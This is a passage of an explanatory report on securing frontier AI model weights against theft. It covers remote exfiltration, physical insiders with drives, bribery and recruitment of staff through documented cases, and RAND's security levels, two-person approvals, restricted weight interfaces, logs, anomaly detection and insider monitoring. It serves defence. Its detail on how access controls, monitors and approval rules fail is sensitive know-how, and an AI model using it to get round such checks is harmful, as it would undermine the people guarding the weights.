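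The researchers preferred the third defence, a forensic watermark. Each copy's weights carry a hidden record of when and where the copy was made, so a company that finds a stolen model can trace the leak. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. But the repair after compression used about 800 times as many tokens, and the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark also does nothing against a thief who runs the model in secret, because the company never gets to examine the stolen weights.

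Better checks on a model's answers could also slow the thief. Brown and colleagues mention a proposal in which a separate computer repeats some of the requests and checks whether the model would have given those answers. Hiding data in the answers would tend to change their wording and so expose the thief.

### A drive in someone's pocket

Brown and colleagues exclude a "physical insider" who could copy the weights to a USB drive. This reasonably keeps the study to one problem, but it leaves out the simplest way to carry a model away. A 2-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket, and at 500 megabytes a second, copying the whole model takes about 67 minutes. The insider needs no fake accounts or hidden messages, and a limit on network traffic has no effect because the data never crosses the network boundary.

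The paper's times therefore apply only to a remote attacker, and a company shouldn't treat them as the minimum time for a theft. Compression also helps the insider, because a model 16 times smaller takes up 125 gigabytes, which would fit on a fingernail-sized memory card and take about four minutes to copy. But the insider would first have to compress the model on the company's computers, and monitoring software might detect the unexplained work.

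The person with the drive could be a bribed employee, or a technician who believes the drive contains diagnostic software. Disabled ports and a ban on personal devices make copying harder. For isolated networks at SL5, RAND also recommends that any storage device leaving the room hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. For a 2-terabyte model the limit is 20 gigabytes, and searchers only have to look for devices other than approved discs. A bag search is less likely to find a memory card than a portable drive, and RAND warns that it may become harder to ensure that people aren't carrying digital devices.

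### Models that have to answer users

A company can put an air gap around the clusters where it trains and studies models, though this makes the work less convenient. It can't do the same for a model it sells over the internet, because questions have to come in and answers have to go out. The inference servers, which hold the weights in memory, therefore need at least an indirect connection to the outside.

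Limits on outgoing data run into the same difficulty. Brown and colleagues assume a service with about 100 million daily users, each of whom receives ten pages of text. That is 3 terabytes a day, more than the whole 2-terabyte model, so a limit on the company's total traffic could not be low enough to protect the weights. Each group of servers needs its own limit. Under RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5 percent of the model a year, one isolated group with a copy of the model could send out about 274 megabytes a day, enough for some 9,000 users. The service would need about 11,000 such groups. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed compressing the text before it leaves, which would reduce the number of groups, but images and video would raise it enormously.

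For SL5, RAND therefore expects production models to run inside sealed hardware, similar to the secure weight module described earlier, that could send out answers but not weights. The company would load a finished model into this hardware inside the isolated network, and no other storage device holding the weights could leave that network. Without such hardware, the company has to copy the weights out of the network every time it releases a model, and someone needs permission to do so.

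## Bribery and recruitment of staff

An employee allowed to copy model weights out of an isolated network could also copy them for an outsider who pays. Few published cases of bribery involve AI developers, so the best evidence comes from other employers, including a carmaker, a cryptocurrency exchange and a navy.

### What an insider can supply

The simplest thing for a bribed employee to sell is a login. With the employee's password and current security code, an attacker can sign in as that employee and start looking for a way to reach the model weights. A hardware security key doesn't help, because the bribed employee can press its button on request.

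An insider can also sell an approval, such as one for a new account or a transfer out of the isolated network. The company's records then show a normal decision by an authorised person, which is one reason to require two or more people to approve sensitive actions (multi-party authorisation). Plugging in a device takes no authority, so an attacker can bribe a cleaner to do it instead of leaving a memory stick in the car park and hoping someone picks it up.

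Staff who can read the data can copy it themselves, or photograph it on the screen with a phone. They can also describe the defences to an attacker, including who has access to the weights and which alerts the security team usually ignores. That takes a single conversation and leaves nothing in the company's logs. The information could save a team of state hackers months of work, though an amateur could do little with it.

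### How recruiters approach people

According to the human intelligence section of RAND's study, recruiters usually begin by looking for people who have access and are vulnerable or influential in some way. They often make contact through work, using a false identity and offering an attractive business proposal or an academic collaboration. Others start a friendship or a romance. Recruiters can meet their targets at conferences, in bars near the office and on online forums.

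A foreign spy trying to recruit an employee doesn't have to reveal who they are or what they want. Most employees would refuse an open request to betray the company to a foreign country, and some would report it. RAND explains that the recruiter can instead choose a story to suit the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks the company is too secretive might meet a supposed campaigner for openness, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear about a plan to slow it down. If the employee reports the approach, the report will describe the recruiter's false identity.

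An employee may not recognise the payment as a bribe. RAND's example is an offer of money to try out a new demonstration product. If the product contains malware, the employee has given the attacker access without deciding to do anything wrong. Training staff to refuse bribes won't prevent this, but requiring them to report any paid work for outsiders might, because they don't have to judge the outsider's motives.

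### Insiders who act without a bribe

Extortion uses a threat in place of a reward. States can jail people or their relatives, but RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where an employee lives and threaten to stab them. Recruiters can also persuade someone to copy one apparently harmless file, then threaten to report it unless the person keeps helping. A bribe can turn into extortion in the same way, because the recruiter can threaten to reveal the payment. A company can make threats of exposure less effective by treating people leniently if they report a first mistake quickly.

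Some insiders act from conviction. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. RAND says Cuba recruited her because she opposed American policy in Central America. A higher salary would probably not have stopped her from spying.

An intelligence service can also train an agent and then help the agent get a job at the target. The scores given earlier suggest that this is a method for states. It is slow and expensive, but RAND notes that many organisations select candidates by similar criteria, so an agent trained for one employer can apply to others with little extra preparation. One of RAND's examples is Kim Philby, who was working for the Soviet Union before he joined British intelligence. North Korea uses a cheaper version. According to US prosecutors, it has placed remote IT workers in many foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn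 wages for the state.

Employees who leave for a rival or start their own company may take files with them, even if nobody recruited them to steal. They often do it to advance their careers, and may tell themselves that the work was theirs anyway.

### Four documented offers

| Target | Person approached | Reported offer | What the briber wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2020 | Employee at a Nevada factory | $1 million | Malware installed on the company's network | The employee reported it, and the FBI arrested the briber |
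| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Contractor's support staff in India | $200 a picture | Customers' account details | Data on more than 69,000 customers leaked |
| BBC, 2025 | Cybersecurity reporter | 15 and later 25 percent of a ransom | A login and security code | No deal |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Employee | $25,000 | Access to the network | The company dismissed the employee |

The Tesla offer came after weeks of preparation. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian who had met the employee years earlier, sent a WhatsApp message in July 2020, then travelled to the United States and spent several days with the employee, including a visit to Lake Tahoe. According to court documents described in *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions* (Pressman, 2020), Kriuchkov revealed the plan in a Reno restaurant after many rounds of drinks. Accomplices would flood Tesla's computers with internet traffic as a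 diversion while the employee installed the malware from a USB stick or an email attachment. The group hoped to extort $4 million.

The employee told Tesla, and Tesla contacted the FBI, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Agents monitored the remaining meetings. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to the time he had already spent in jail, about nine months, followed by deportation. SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* gives the bribe as $500,000, half of Pressman's figure.

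At Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, the criminals approached support staff employed by an outside contractor, TaskUs. According to a lawsuit against TaskUs, described in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), an employee at the contractor's centre in Indore began stealing data in September 2024 and, with an accomplice, recruited colleagues, including team leaders. They allegedly photographed customers' accounts for $200 a picture, and the employee sometimes took 200 pictures a day. At that rate the employee's pictures would have earned $40,000 a day, so the fee may not have applied to every picture. TaskUs denies the lawsuit's claims and says it found only two employees who stole data.

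The thieves used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. Coinbase put the cost at up to $400 million. The thieves also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. That December, Coinbase's chief executive announced that a former support agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

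In *'You'll never need to work again'*, BBC reporter Tidy describes receiving an unsolicited offer on the messaging app Signal. The sender claimed to represent Medusa, a ransomware gang, and wanted access to Tidy's work laptop so that the gang could steal or lock the BBC's data and demand payment. Tidy played along with an editor's approval. The gang offered to deposit half a bitcoin, about $55,000, as proof that it would pay. When Tidy stalled after three days, the gang lost patience and bombarded the reporter's phone with login requests, hoping for one accidental tap on "accept". The BBC disconnected Tidy's account completely, and the gang apologised and repeated its offer. When Tidy didn't reply, the sender deleted the Signal account.

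The gang seems to have picked the wrong person, as it wrongly assumed that the reporter had high-level access to the BBC's systems. A criminal who makes offers by message loses little from such a mistake because each attempt involves almost no time or risk, whereas Kriuchkov spent weeks on one person and went to jail.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in November 2025 that it had dismissed an insider who had shared pictures of a computer screen with outsiders. Hackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had agreed to pay $25,000 for access. They said they received login cookies (small files that keep a user signed in), but the company had already cut off the insider's access. CrowdStrike said the hackers never got into its systems. The $25,000 figure comes only from the hackers, who might have understated it to make a security company's staff seem cheap to bribe.

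NCC Group, a British security firm, says that ransomware gangs increasingly recruit employees, contractors and business partners, and that IT staff are common targets because one account can give access to many parts of a network. These gangs want data they can hold to ransom, but a bribed IT administrator at an AI company could give similar access to someone who wants the model weights.

As of early December 2026, no public case appears to show an outsider bribing a frontier AI developer's employee for weights or algorithmic insights. The criminal complaint against the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder does not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings, as Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. Prosecutors in Taiwan have detained an Nvidia employee, but their investigation concerns chip smuggling,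 according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

The most thoroughly examined insider theft from an AI developer is Linwei Ding's from Google, though it involved no proven bribe. Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, in spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on a company laptop, then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He continued for about a year.

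A security tool that only checks for downloads or forwarding of confidential documents could miss this kind of copying, because the original never leaves. Monitoring uploads to personal accounts would have been more useful. But the account was on Google's own cloud service, so blocking other companies' storage services would not have prevented the uploads.

Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's announcement gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which may cover only those with trade secrets. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) lists details of Google's AI chips, its custom network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. A competitor could use this material to build better training clusters, although none of it could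 be run as a model.

While still at Google, Ding became involved with Rongshu, a Chinese technology company that offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's city government, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

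According to the 2024 indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building in December 2023, making it look as if Ding was working there when Ding was in China. The colleague may have thought of this as a small favour. A badge record shows only where the badge was used, so a company should compare it with other evidence. If an employee's badge is scanned in California while their laptop signs in from Beijing, the company should call them to find out why.

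That same month, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer. Police arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, as Fortune (2024) reported, and prosecutors later added charges, for a total of 14. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14, seven for theft and seven for economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

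On 20 August 2026, judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions and acquitted Ding of all seven counts. The charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The prosecutors' evidence of this intention came mostly from September 2023 onwards, several months after the uploads had ended. They argued that the download in December was part of the same crime, but Chhabria said they had not presented it to the jury as a theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government. He found that Ding had, at most, later developed an intention "to make money off the Chinese government".

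The seven theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. The sentence also included a fine, which Business Today gives as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives as $2,500. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. The law behind the sanctions covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of trade secrets, with or without a link to a foreign government.

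Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This should worry other AI companies more than a skilled operation would, because Ding still copied files for a year from Google, one of the world's largest technology companies.

### What a bribe costs and what it buys

The $1 million offered at Tesla is about 1.3 percent of the $78 million that GPT-4's training reportedly cost. The comparison makes bribery look more favorable than it is, because a bribe might get the attacker only a login and not a trained model. But an attacker could pay ten people $1 million each for less than 13 percent of GPT-4's reported training cost.

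Buying a software flaw is a closer alternative, since it also gives the attacker a way in. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. An attacker can use a flaw against many targets without the risk of an insider going to the police, but the flaw loses much of its value once the software maker fixes it. An insider can explain what the attacker finds after getting in, but works for only one company and may change their mind. States already have teams that find flaws and recruit people, so each extra operation costs them much less than the market price.

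The ransomware cases suggest that criminals set bribes as a share of what they expect to make. Kriuchkov's group offered a quarter of the sum it hoped to extort, and Medusa's final offer was also a quarter. If a buyer valued a stolen model at the nearly $200 million that Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, a quarter would be nearly $50 million. No known criminal has offered close to that much, and finding a buyer would be difficult. A state that wanted the model for itself wouldn't need a buyer. The published bribes are therefore a poor guide to the most that someone might pay.

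For a purely selfish employee, accepting a bribe makes financial sense if

B > p × L

where B is the bribe, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the value of everything the employee would then lose. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year in pay and shares, and would lose five years of this, or $5 million. At a 20 percent chance of getting caught, the break-even bribe is $1 million. For a contractor who earns $10,000 a year and would also lose five years' income, it is $10,000. These are invented figures, and the fear of prison, loyalty to colleagues and a conscience would raise both sums, for many people beyond any price.

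In the formula, the expected chance of getting caught also matters as much as pay. If the engineer believes the chance is only 2 percent, the break-even bribe falls to $100,000. An employer can raise that figure again by making monitoring visible and acting openly on the findings. Shares that pay out over several years also help, because the employee would lose the unpaid part if caught. Someone who is about to leave has less to lose, so the weeks before a resignation deserve particular attention.

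Employees who steal or sell secrets risk prison, but the length of the sentence is hard to predict. A court sentenced Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor accused of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, to 200 months, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*. The Department also reported that an engineer received 46 months for stealing trade secrets after he transferred more than 3,600 files from a Californian company, some on technology for detecting missile launches. Ding received less than 12 months. An employee who considers only the lightest of these sentences may think the risk acceptable.

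An attacker who offers an employee a bribe risks being reported. Suppose that 5 percent of employees would accept an offer, 20 percent would report it and the rest would ignore it. An attacker who approached them one at a time would have a 20 percent chance (5 ÷ 25) of an acceptance before the first report. If half the staff would report an offer, the chance would fall to about 9 percent (5 ÷ 55). Training staff to report offers can therefore protect colleagues who might have accepted one, provided that the security team warns other staff quickly.

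Reporting a bribe offer doesn't always put the briber at risk of being caught. The FBI could arrest Kriuchkov because he had come to Nevada, but the person who contacted the BBC reporter could be anywhere. States can also work through intermediaries who don't know who they are working for. The company still learns from the report that someone is trying to recruit its staff and which team they are interested in, so it should thank the employee and never treat the approach as a reason to suspect them.

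### Whether good pay protects a company

High pay may make staff at leading AI companies somewhat harder to bribe, because few strangers could offer enough to tempt them. A $25,000 bribe would mean little to an engineer with millions in shares, and the Tesla employee turned down a sum that would have changed most people's lives.

Well-paid staff can still be tempted by money, because a high income doesn't prevent gambling debts, an expensive divorce or greed. Peter Williams had been the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of such tools and selling them to a Russian broker, which had promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner, according to King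 & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

Money also isn't the only motive. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, found that about 80 percent of the Americans who had begun spying since 1990 received no payment. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive. Some were probably caught before anyone could pay them, and government spies may differ from engineers in private companies. Even so, the finding suggests that a good salary doesn't remove most of the danger.

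Insiders often have mixed motives and may misreport them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, claimed he did it purely for money, but RAND notes that people who knew him suggested other reasons too. An employee who feels cheated out of a promotion may accept a bribe that a contented colleague on the same salary would refuse. A company can reduce this risk by handling complaints fairly and giving staff a safe way to raise concerns about its conduct. An employee who believes the company is hiding a danger, and finds that nobody inside will listen, is an easier target for a recruiter posing as a campaigner.

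The argument's main weakness is that it considers only the best-paid staff. Data-centre technicians, guards, cleaners and outsourced support workers don't have millions in shares, and some of them can touch the servers or reset a password. The Coinbase criminals did not need to bribe a well-paid engineer in San Francisco. Tidy mentions that police in Brazil arrested an IT worker in 2025 for selling login details to hackers, in a breach that cost a bank $100 million. An AI company that pays its researchers generously but gives important access to its cheapest contractor is still vulnerable to smaller bribes.

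### What vetting can and cannot find

Before hiring someone, an employer can check identity, qualifications, previous jobs and, where the law allows, criminal records and serious debts. These checks catch people with invented careers and some planted candidates. Checking identity again on the first day and occasionally afterwards makes it harder for one person to do the interview and another to do the work. However, a patient state can give an agent a real degree and career, so there may be no false information for the checks to uncover.

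Vetting new hires also can't predict what they will do years later. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before the copying began. A criminal record check couldn't have predicted how the Tesla employee, who had no record, would respond to the offer. Repeated checks would have had a better chance of catching Ding, who was running a company and talking to investors while still employed by Google. Requiring staff to declare outside jobs and businesses, and checking their answers against public company registers, would be cheaper and less intrusive than investigating their private lives.

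AI companies are hiring counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for such jobs in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Its headline puts pay for former intelligence staff at $500,000. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The same article quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who says that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, though Strider has a commercial interest in that view. The hiring figures show that AI companies take the threat seriously, but they don't measure whether the new staff have stopped anyone.

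Vetting is most contentious when it concerns nationality. After the OpenAI arrest, Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, described a fierce debate about Silicon Valley's reliance on foreign staff. Some technology leaders consider it a security risk. Others want to recruit more people from abroad, and a senior member of OpenAI's national security team had proposed in April giving them a faster route to citizenship. President Trump had just awarded national medals to six technology leaders, five of whom were immigrants.

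A serious argument for asking about foreign ties is that some governments threaten emigrants' relatives, so an employee with parents in such a country may face pressure that colleagues do not. Herbig also found that foreign connections were more common among Americans who had begun spying since 1990 than among earlier spies. But a company that screens by nationality will mostly reject innocent people.

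Suppose that five people in a company of 5,000 would steal its secrets, and that the 1,500 staff from countries on a watch list are three times as likely as their colleagues to be thieves. On average, fewer than three of the five would be among the 1,500. Excluding everyone from the listed countries would remove about 1,497 honest employees and still leave about two thieves, whom managers might then watch less carefully.

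The Tesla case is awkward for supporters of exclusion too. The employee who reported the plot to the company was a Russian immigrant. A ban on Russian staff would have excluded that employee, and the gang could have approached someone else. People who share a recruiter's language and background may be the most likely to receive an offer, and therefore to be able to report one. They will be less willing to report it if they expect their employer to suspect them.

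Ding's trial also shows the danger of assuming that a Chinese thief with Chinese business partners is working for the Chinese state. The jury accepted that conclusion, but the judge found that no rational jury could have reached it on the evidence. No judge or jury reviews an employer's suspicions, and a rejected candidate may never learn of the company's doubts or get a chance to answer them.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American AI companies can protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers if they base vetting on risk. A fair version would match the checks to the job. Everyone who can approve a transfer of weights would go through the same thorough checks, wherever they were born, while someone who designs the company's website would not. Questions about foreign ties would concern specific facts, such as a second employer,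 an undeclared payment or a relative whom a government has threatened. A person with a threatened relative may need help more than suspicion, and the company could offer to move them to work of no interest to a foreign government.

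## Limiting what any one person can do

Even careful vetting leaves a company with some employees who might one day take a bribe, and it doesn't stop an attacker from taking over an honest employee's laptop. A company can prepare for both by limiting what a single account can do. A rule that blocks requests to copy model weights works whether an engineer sent the request willingly, under threat or not at all. RAND treats two such limits as critical for SL3: fewer people with access to the weights, and software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them.

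### The arithmetic of access

Suppose that each person with access has a 0.5 percent chance of accepting an attacker's offer, and that each decides independently. The rate is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. The chance that at least one of n people accepts is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

This gives 9.5 percent for 20 people and 63 percent for 200.

With multi-party authorisation, one acceptance is not enough. If any two people with access can approve a copy of the weights, the attacker needs at least two acceptances, and the chance of getting them is

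1 − 0.995ⁿ − (n × 0.005 × 0.995ⁿ⁻¹)

The part in brackets is the chance that exactly one person accepts. For 20 people, the result is about 0.45 percent.

| People with access | At least one accepts | At least two accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% |

A two-person rule is much weaker in a large group. With 200 people, it leaves a 26 percent chance of compromise, which is higher than with 20 people and no rule. A company therefore gains most by both keeping the group small and requiring two people to act together.

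Separating the people who request copies from the people who approve them also helps. If any two of 30 people could arrange a copy, the chance would be about 1 percent. If 20 of them could only request and the other 10 could only approve, it would fall to 0.47 percent, because the attacker would need one person from each group.

These figures assume that the attacker can approach everyone before anybody reports an offer. This assumption favors the attacker, especially when the group is large.

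### How two approvals can become one

The 0.45 percent figure also depends on the two people deciding independently, but an attacker with one insider can use that person to get the second approval.

The insider might recruit a colleague. A friend at work knows who is unhappy or short of money and can raise the subject more safely than a stranger. In the Coinbase case, the first employee allegedly recruited others, including team leaders. If the first insider had a 10 percent chance of persuading a colleague, the overall chance for 20 people would triple to about 1.4 percent.

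The insider might also steal a colleague's login, or an outsider might take over two employees' computers. At SL4, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve and submit a change to the software that controls access to the weights. The delay gives several people time to see and block a change that an attacker with two hijacked computers could otherwise propose and approve overnight.

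An insider can get past a careless reviewer without recruiting a second person or stealing a login. A reviewer who handles 30 requests a day and has never seen a malicious one may stop reading them closely. If reviewers approve 30 percent of malicious requests and an insider can make five attempts that look routine, the chance that at least one gets through is 83 percent. For a group of 20, the overall risk would then be about 8 percent, nearly as high as with no second approver.

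A company can reduce this risk by keeping approval requests rare and sending them to people who understand the work. RAND suggests that security teams stage suspicious approaches to see whether employees report them. Security teams could also test approvers by sending them fake requests they should reject. RAND also warns against ways around the rule, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the files. Engineers like to have these shortcuts for emergencies, but an attacker can create an emergency to get one used.

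### Using the weights without copying them

Most people who work with a model don't need to see its weights. Someone testing its answers only has to send text and read the replies. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends that nobody, including authorised staff, have direct read access to any copy of the weights, and it outlines three ways for staff to work without it.

One way to limit what researchers can do is to let them use the model only through functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, the function accepts text and returns text. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, needs two functions. The first runs a researcher's data through the model and returns the results from its last layer. The researcher's own code calculates corrections to those results and sends them back. The second function passes the corrections backwards through the model and returns only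 those that apply to the original inputs. This way, the researcher can train the model without receiving its weights.

The security team has to look for functions that leak the weights a little at a time. If a function returns a single weight, a program could call it once for every weight in the model. At a million calls a second, copying a trillion weights would take less than 12 days. A loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, can leak weights too. If researchers may write any formula and see the score, they can write one whose score is the value of the first weight, then one for the second, and so on.

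Another option lets researchers run any code on a server that limits how much data can leave, as described earlier. The third option is a guarded room with an isolated network, where engineers can do anything with the weights but can't bring electronic storage in or out. The room gives them the most freedom, but it costs more and is hard to provide for a large staff.

All three options slow down research. RAND notes that many existing ways of working fit none of them because they give full access to the weights. Its examples include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability researchers often don't know in advance what to look for, so a short list of approved functions seriously limits them. Some of this work helps make models safer, so the slowdown is harder to dismiss as an inconvenience.

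An engineer who can change the restricted software could add a copying function to it. RAND therefore treats editing that software as a sensitive action, like accessing the weights, and requires at least two people to approve updates.

### How many people should have access

RAND's SL3 limits how many people may have each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on a server with limited output, up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Their permissions expire unless renewed. A senior executive, such as the head of information security, must be among those who approve each copy of the full weights.

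The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such limits are strict enough. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. RAND argues that restricted interfaces can make the choice much easier.

That answer is partly persuasive. If 200 researchers can use only well-designed functions, an attacker who bribes one of them can use those functions but doesn't get a copy of the model. The arithmetic above therefore strongly supports limiting how many people can copy the weights or change the software that protects them, but it gives little reason to limit how many can use the model.

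The official list of people with access may also leave people out. If a company authorises 20 researchers but employs 80 administrators who could give themselves access or reset an authorised user's password, it has 100 people to guard against.

A short list of people who can approve transfers has drawbacks too. Illness or a holiday can stop urgent work, and the people on the list become more valuable targets for bribery and threats. SL5 includes bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and staff who handle sensitive material, protection that few companies could offer to hundreds of people.

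### From SL3 to SL5

The table gives some of the measures in RAND's three highest levels. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every public route to the servers; frequent searches for intruders, perhaps hourly | Guards and digital systems that keep out any one or two people who lack further approval | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works on the system alone |
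| Devices | Regular searches for unauthorised devices, perhaps monthly; dedicated machines for the weights | No phones, laptops or USB sticks near the weights; no unneeded cameras, speakers or ports on the machines | Frequent inspections, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables |
| Staff | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access | Monitoring modelled on the US reliability programme for nuclear-weapons staff; occasional integrity tests | Physical protection for executives and people with sensitive access |
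| Approvals | At least two people for changes to sensitive software | A 24-hour delay for changes to the software that controls access | Several people for any data that leaves the isolated network |
| Security team | Two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more | A dedicated team that looks for unknown software flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

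A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. If each independent layer had a 10 percent chance of failing, an attacker would get through four layers one time in 10,000. But an administrator with full rights over all four could open them all, so the protection would be closer to that of one layer than four. Different teams should therefore run different layers.

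SL5 was out of reach in 2024 partly because some of the necessary equipment, including sealed hardware for running models, did not exist. RAND thought some of the work could take years and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies.

The experts also disagreed more as the levels rose, though they largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At the top, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those likely to damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed starting points, and RAND says they are not a standard that companies can comply with.

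### Logs, alerts and decoys

Logs let a company discover misuse that its limits failed to prevent, as long as the insider can't erase them. At SL2, RAND calls for a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. An administrator might still find a way to change it, so at SL4 RAND calls for protecting logs with hardware. One method is to send them to a separate, isolated network through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Someone who takes over the main system can send false entries through the diode but can't delete the true ones.

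Anomaly detection software looks for activity that departs from the normal pattern. At SL3, the warning signs include a sudden rise in traffic, very long connections and outputs too large for a human to read. The software also has to add up each user's activity over many sessions, because a patient thief will take a little at a time. Linwei Ding copied files from Google for about a year, and his copying on any one day may not have looked unusual.

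SL4 is stricter and requires staff to define a small set of normal behaviours for the systems that hold the weights. Any other behaviour triggers an alert, which stays open until someone can explain it. This can catch attack methods that no one had anticipated. However, it works much better for a server that does the same job all day than for a research team whose work changes often, and RAND accepts that a company may have to apply it only to its most important systems.

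A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee should open. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to touch a honeypot, so an alert from one is unusually easy to interpret. But RAND reports that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. They work against insiders only if very few employees know where they are, so RAND would hide their locations from most staff.

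A company can also simulate theft to find gaps in its defences before an attacker does. At SL3, an outside team receives real employee credentials and tries to access the weights. At SL4, the company places software next to the weights that repeatedly tries to copy itself out to the internet.

### Whether insider monitoring works

An insider-threat programme combines these technical measures with background checks, training, a way to report concerns and people to investigate them. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of exfiltration between 1985 and 2017. In almost 40 percent of cases, other people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest.

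This is a good reason to make reporting easy, since some of those people might have spoken up earlier. It is weaker evidence that colleagues can pick out a thief, because the study found no such warning in most of the cases. A study of convicted people also can't show how many innocent employees worked odd hours, got divorced or quarreled with their managers.

Even an accurate monitoring system produces mostly false alarms when thieves are rare. Take the company from the discussion of vetting, with 5,000 staff and five thieves. Suppose monitoring flags 90 percent of the thieves and 1 percent of the honest staff over a year. It would flag four or five thieves and about 50 honest people, so about 11 out of every 12 suspects would be innocent. If it flagged 1 percent of honest staff every month, investigators would face about 600 false alarms a year and would probably stop taking alarms seriously.

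At the same monthly false-alarm rate, monitoring only 20 people who can copy the weights would produce two or three false alarms a year, few enough for someone to investigate each one properly. A short access list therefore makes monitoring more useful as well as making bribery harder.

False alarms can also damage trust. An innocent employee may resent being investigated, and colleagues who hear of it may stop reporting suspicious approaches. Those reports are one of the company's best sources of warning and are more reliable than the alarms.

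Most engineers will accept having their access to the weights logged, much as bank staff accept cameras in the vault, but they are more likely to object if their employer reads their private messages. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors access to the weights, because this may deter misuse. At SL4, it also recommends some monitoring systems that most employees can't see. A company can do both if it is open about what it monitors and keeps only the technical details secret.

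RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, although at least some forms have deterred it. RAND also wants staff to know how to report suspicions outside the company, for example to the FBI, in case the suspect is a senior official.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its rivals do, but says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

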